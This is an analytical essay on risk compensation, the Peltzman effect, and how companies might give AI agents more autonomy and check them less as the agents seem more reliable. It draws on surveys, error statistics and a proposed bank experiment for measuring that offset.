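*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports three experiments in which people took more risks when automation was more reliable, partly because they felt more in control. But they took fewer risks when the automation did more of the task, because they felt less in control. A company may use a more reliable AI system to automate more of a job, so the two effects could work against each other. The experiments also tested individuals rather than companies, so participants did not have to justify their choices to a finance director.

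Companies have a clear motive to delegate. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had built 86 AI agents in use or in pilot projects. Of those who gave their reasons, 80% wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spent on tasks. Only 12% mentioned reducing risk.

This motive gets stronger as a company automates more of a process. Suppose ten people each spend an hour on a loan application, one after another, and AI can do any of the steps almost instantly. Automating one step cuts the process from ten hours to nine, making it 11% faster. When only two human steps remain, automating one cuts the time from two hours to one, doubling the speed. Companies will probably keep people longest on the most consequential decisions, so the pressure to delegate to AI will be greatest where mistakes do the most harm.

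*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, to companies that use AI agents to develop AI. It cites an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. The pressure to reduce this waiting would exist even if the AI had not become more reliable, so a company that gives in to it is not necessarily compensating for added safety.

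Freedom to change is harder to judge, because it depends on who is deciding. A clerk can't raise the AI's payment limit, but a manager can, and official guidance may encourage managers to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using data on agents' performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. A company that follows this advice will, as a matter of policy, let agents take more consequential actions without approval. That is reasonable if the data cover the kind of decision the agents are newly allowed to make.

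### What companies let AI do without review

In 2025, most companies kept their agents under close control. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 16 of which followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Some agents could read data but not change anything. Others recommended an action and waited for an expert to approve it. Companies often tried agents on their own staff first, because mistakes there had milder consequences.

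The teams imposed these limits largely because agents were unreliable. By Elvik's reasoning, this makes later compensation more likely. The teams may relax the limits once agents become more reliable, as drivers who slow down for a narrow road may speed up once it is widened. Their caution in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that they will stay cautious. However, Pan and colleagues studied each agent only once, and they think frequent human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice.

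More recent figures are incomplete. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which people verified 69% of the decisions that agents made. The figure does not show whether the other 31% were trivial or consequential. In one questionnaire from *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven software teams, 32 of 33 people said that their agent could take actions such as editing files or running commands, but their answers did not establish which actions needed approval.

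Companies that develop advanced AI seem to have delegated the most to it. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that AI did most of a task while people supervised it and approved the result. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people reviewed about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people reviewed at most one in a million of all transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. But this estimate counts only dedicated safety reviews, and engineers also see agents' work when they supervise or use it.

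People at these companies still made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. We would expect this if the companies were gradually giving AI higher-stakes decisions, but also if they intended to keep certain decisions with people permanently. Tracking the same permissions over several years would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Companies also probably don't decide how much to delegate by measuring reliability. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with known answers). They relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring of the agent in use. Among the survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's output. If people check less carefully as they come to trust the agent, they will find fewer errors, and the agent will appear to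 have improved.

### Companies can count errors, up to a point

A company has much better information about common errors than a driver has about crashes. Someone can drive badly for years without crashing, but a company that processes 100,000 invoices at a 1% error rate makes about 1,000 errors. Its auditors can check a sample, and its managers can set a budget for losses from errors and lower the AI's payment limit when losses exceed that budget.

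This advantage disappears for rare decisions. If auditors check *n* decisions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. They would need about 150 error-free decisions to show that the rate is below 2%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A company that makes 50 very large payments a year would take three years to reach 150, and would probably have replaced the AI system by then.

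Some errors also take a long time to appear. One of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and feedback on its mistakes comes only through later financial losses or delays for patients. Even quick detection doesn't always stop the harm quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours.

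Some companies publicly acknowledge that supervision can fail. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a Palantir document which says that people supervising autonomous vehicles can make an emergency worse, because long periods of inactivity leave them unprepared to intervene. But organisations do not always act on dangers they know about. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the faulty seal that caused the space shuttle Challenger disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people there came to accept warning signs as normal. Managers who raise an AI system's limits after every uneventful quarter could make a similar mistake.

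Outside scrutiny may matter more than a company's own rules. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Paradox*, found that pressure to deploy new technology quickly can displace governance. They add that AI in engineered systems, such as power grids, faces much more scrutiny than ordinary business software. Risk compensation should therefore be easier to find where companies use AI in ordinary business software, such as accounting, than where they use it in engineered systems.

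Companies may also delegate too little. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters overrode 15% of the recommendations from an AI that was right more than 99% of the time. Managers have a reason to be overcautious if they take the blame for an AI system's mistakes but get no credit for the human mistakes it prevents.

### When AI is less reliable than it looks

People respond to how safe they think something is. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which a road becomes more dangerous if drivers' sense of safety increases more than their actual safety does.

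The same can happen with AI. Suppose a company raises the loss per error by 50% each time it believes the error rate has halved. If the error rate really halves, expected loss falls by 25% instead of 50%, so the offset is 50%. But if the developer's tests suggest that the error rate has fallen by three-quarters, when on the company's own work it has only halved, the company applies its rule twice and raises the loss per error to 2.25 times its old level. Expected loss then rises by 12.5%, and the offset is 125%. The larger offset comes from overestimating the improvement, not from a greater willingness to take risks.

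A score from single attempts is one such number. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four related questions. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across related questions and repeated attempts.

Much of this drop may be simple arithmetic. If a model gets 97% of answers right and its errors are unrelated, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97 to the power 4). So the lower score does not imply that the model is much worse at any one question than its 97% suggests. It is still a useful warning for companies, because an agent's job can have many steps. At 97% per step, an agent that did not correct its own errors would complete ten steps without a mistake 74% of the time, and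 50 steps only 22% of the time. A manager who took 97% to be the chance of finishing the whole job would delegate too much.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, so a company whose AI did well on typed invoices might see more errors if it started using the same AI on photographs of receipts. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the company can't use their figures to predict the error rate in its accounts department.

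A system's good record in one setting can lead people to overlook its dangers in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. A newer AI model can also be worse for a particular job. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones could break their agents.

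### The argument against safety measures

Opponents of regulation sometimes use the Peltzman effect to argue that safety rules do not work. FEE's *Can Safety Regulations Make Us Less Safe?* (2017) asks readers to imagine a car with a six-inch dagger in the steering wheel instead of an airbag, and suggests that its driver would stay further behind the car ahead.

That is probably true, but the dagger would not necessarily save lives. Suppose a serious crash kills 1% of drivers with airbags and 50% of drivers with daggers. Drivers with daggers would have to avoid 98% of their serious crashes to be as safe as drivers with airbags, and no amount of care prevents every crash that someone else causes.

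The usual reply is that people offset only part of the benefit. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a column by a safety researcher, gives the example of American football players, who take more risks in protective equipment but suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people came closer to mask wearers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that this at most partly offset the benefit of the mask.

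Later research gave good reasons to reject Peltzman's estimate of a virtually complete offset, but it did not prove that drivers failed to compensate at all. Some critics of risk compensation overstate the case against it. *Give PrEP a chance*, which questions the use of the concept in debates about PrEP (medication that prevents HIV infection), claims that later research proved Peltzman's results wrong.

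A partial offset can still change whether a measure is worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs $60 million a year and would prevent $100 million of harm if nobody changed their behaviour. With a 50% offset, it prevents only $50 million. But people also gain something from the extra risk, such as shorter journeys. If that gain is worth more than $10 million, the rule is still worthwhile.

Maheshri and Winston apply this kind of reasoning to seat belts. They argue that the state laws of 1985 to 1995 were ill-advised, because belts saved fewer lives than policymakers expected and many drivers disliked wearing them. They infer the strength of this dislike from the roughly one-third of drivers who still went without belts in 1995. But people may also break a law out of habit or because they underestimate the danger, so the number of unbelted drivers is a poor measure of how much belts bothered people.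 Maheshri and Winston also warn against requiring carmakers to install autonomous safety features before there is good evidence of the benefits.

A company could use the same argument to reject an AI monitoring tool, saying that staff would rely on it and check less. The argument justifies leaving the tool out only if the offset would exceed 100% or the remaining benefit would not cover the cost. Often the company would do better to install the tool and leave the AI's payment limit unchanged.

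### What laboratories and accident records miss

These disputes last partly because most data capture only part of an offset. Laboratory experiments can show that people take more risks, but the participants are rarely in danger. In Gamble and Walker's experiment, a helmet could not make the balloon game safer, so there was no safety gain to offset. Cameras in cars record real driving, but Maheshri and Winston point out that drivers may behave differently when they know someone is watching. The most dangerous drivers may also refuse to take part.

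Police records cover real danger but include only people who crashed. Suppose a safety device halves the chance of dying in a crash, and drivers respond by having 50% more crashes. Deaths per crash halve in the police records, but total deaths fall by only 25% instead of 50%. Half the safety gain has been offset, and researchers who looked only at deaths per crash would miss it.

A company's records of AI errors can mislead even more, because they include only the errors that somebody found. If staff check half as carefully, they may report half as many errors while more errors reach customers, so the records would seem to show an improvement as the danger grew.

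Measuring an offset requires an estimate of what would have happened had behaviour stayed the same. Crash tests, and comparisons of people in the same crash, help to provide that estimate. State death rates show what happened, but on their own they cannot show how much benefit drivers gave up. For this purpose, Maheshri and Winston are therefore too harsh when they conclude that crash tests and police reports are of little use for safety policy.

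Maheshri and Winston also note that carmakers introduced driver-assistance features at different times on different versions of the same model, which let researchers compare otherwise identical vehicles. A company that upgrades its AI one office at a time could produce similarly useful data, provided it does not start with its best-run offices.

### How a company could measure its own offset

Suppose a bank has 60 branches where an AI system approves payments, and a more reliable version becomes available. The bank could randomly assign 20 branches to keep the old version, 20 to get the new one without an announcement, and 20 to get the new one with the developer's reliability figures. Managers in every branch could still change the AI's payment limit and the amount of human review. Researchers would count losses from all payment errors, including those made by staff, so that moving work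 from people to AI would not distort the results.

The researchers would also need to know how much the new version should have helped. They could run both versions on the same past payments, keeping the old payment limits and assuming that staff caught the same share of errors. The results might look like this:

| | Yearly loss per branch | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | $50,000 | – |
| New version, if behaviour had not changed | $25,000 | 0% |
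| New version, no announcement | $29,000 | 16% |
| New version, with reliability figures | $45,000 | 80% |

Both groups of upgraded branches have the same AI, so the difference between 16% and 80% would come from what managers had heard about it. Hedlund's first condition predicts such a difference, though the gap might shrink as managers in the other branches noticed that errors had become rarer.

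Large losses are rare and could dominate the results of a small study. The researchers should therefore also record the payment limits, the share of payments that people review and how many errors the reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the last of these by planting flaws and counting how many get past both automated monitors and people. American airport security already tests screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray displays. Reviewers may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results could overstate how well they normally check. The planted errors should be rare, because frequent ones would give staff a reason to stay alert.

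The study would need to run for at least a year or two, because managers might wait for several good quarters before raising a limit. If branches with the new version raised their limits no more than the others and checked payments just as carefully, that would be strong evidence against the analogy, at least for this bank.
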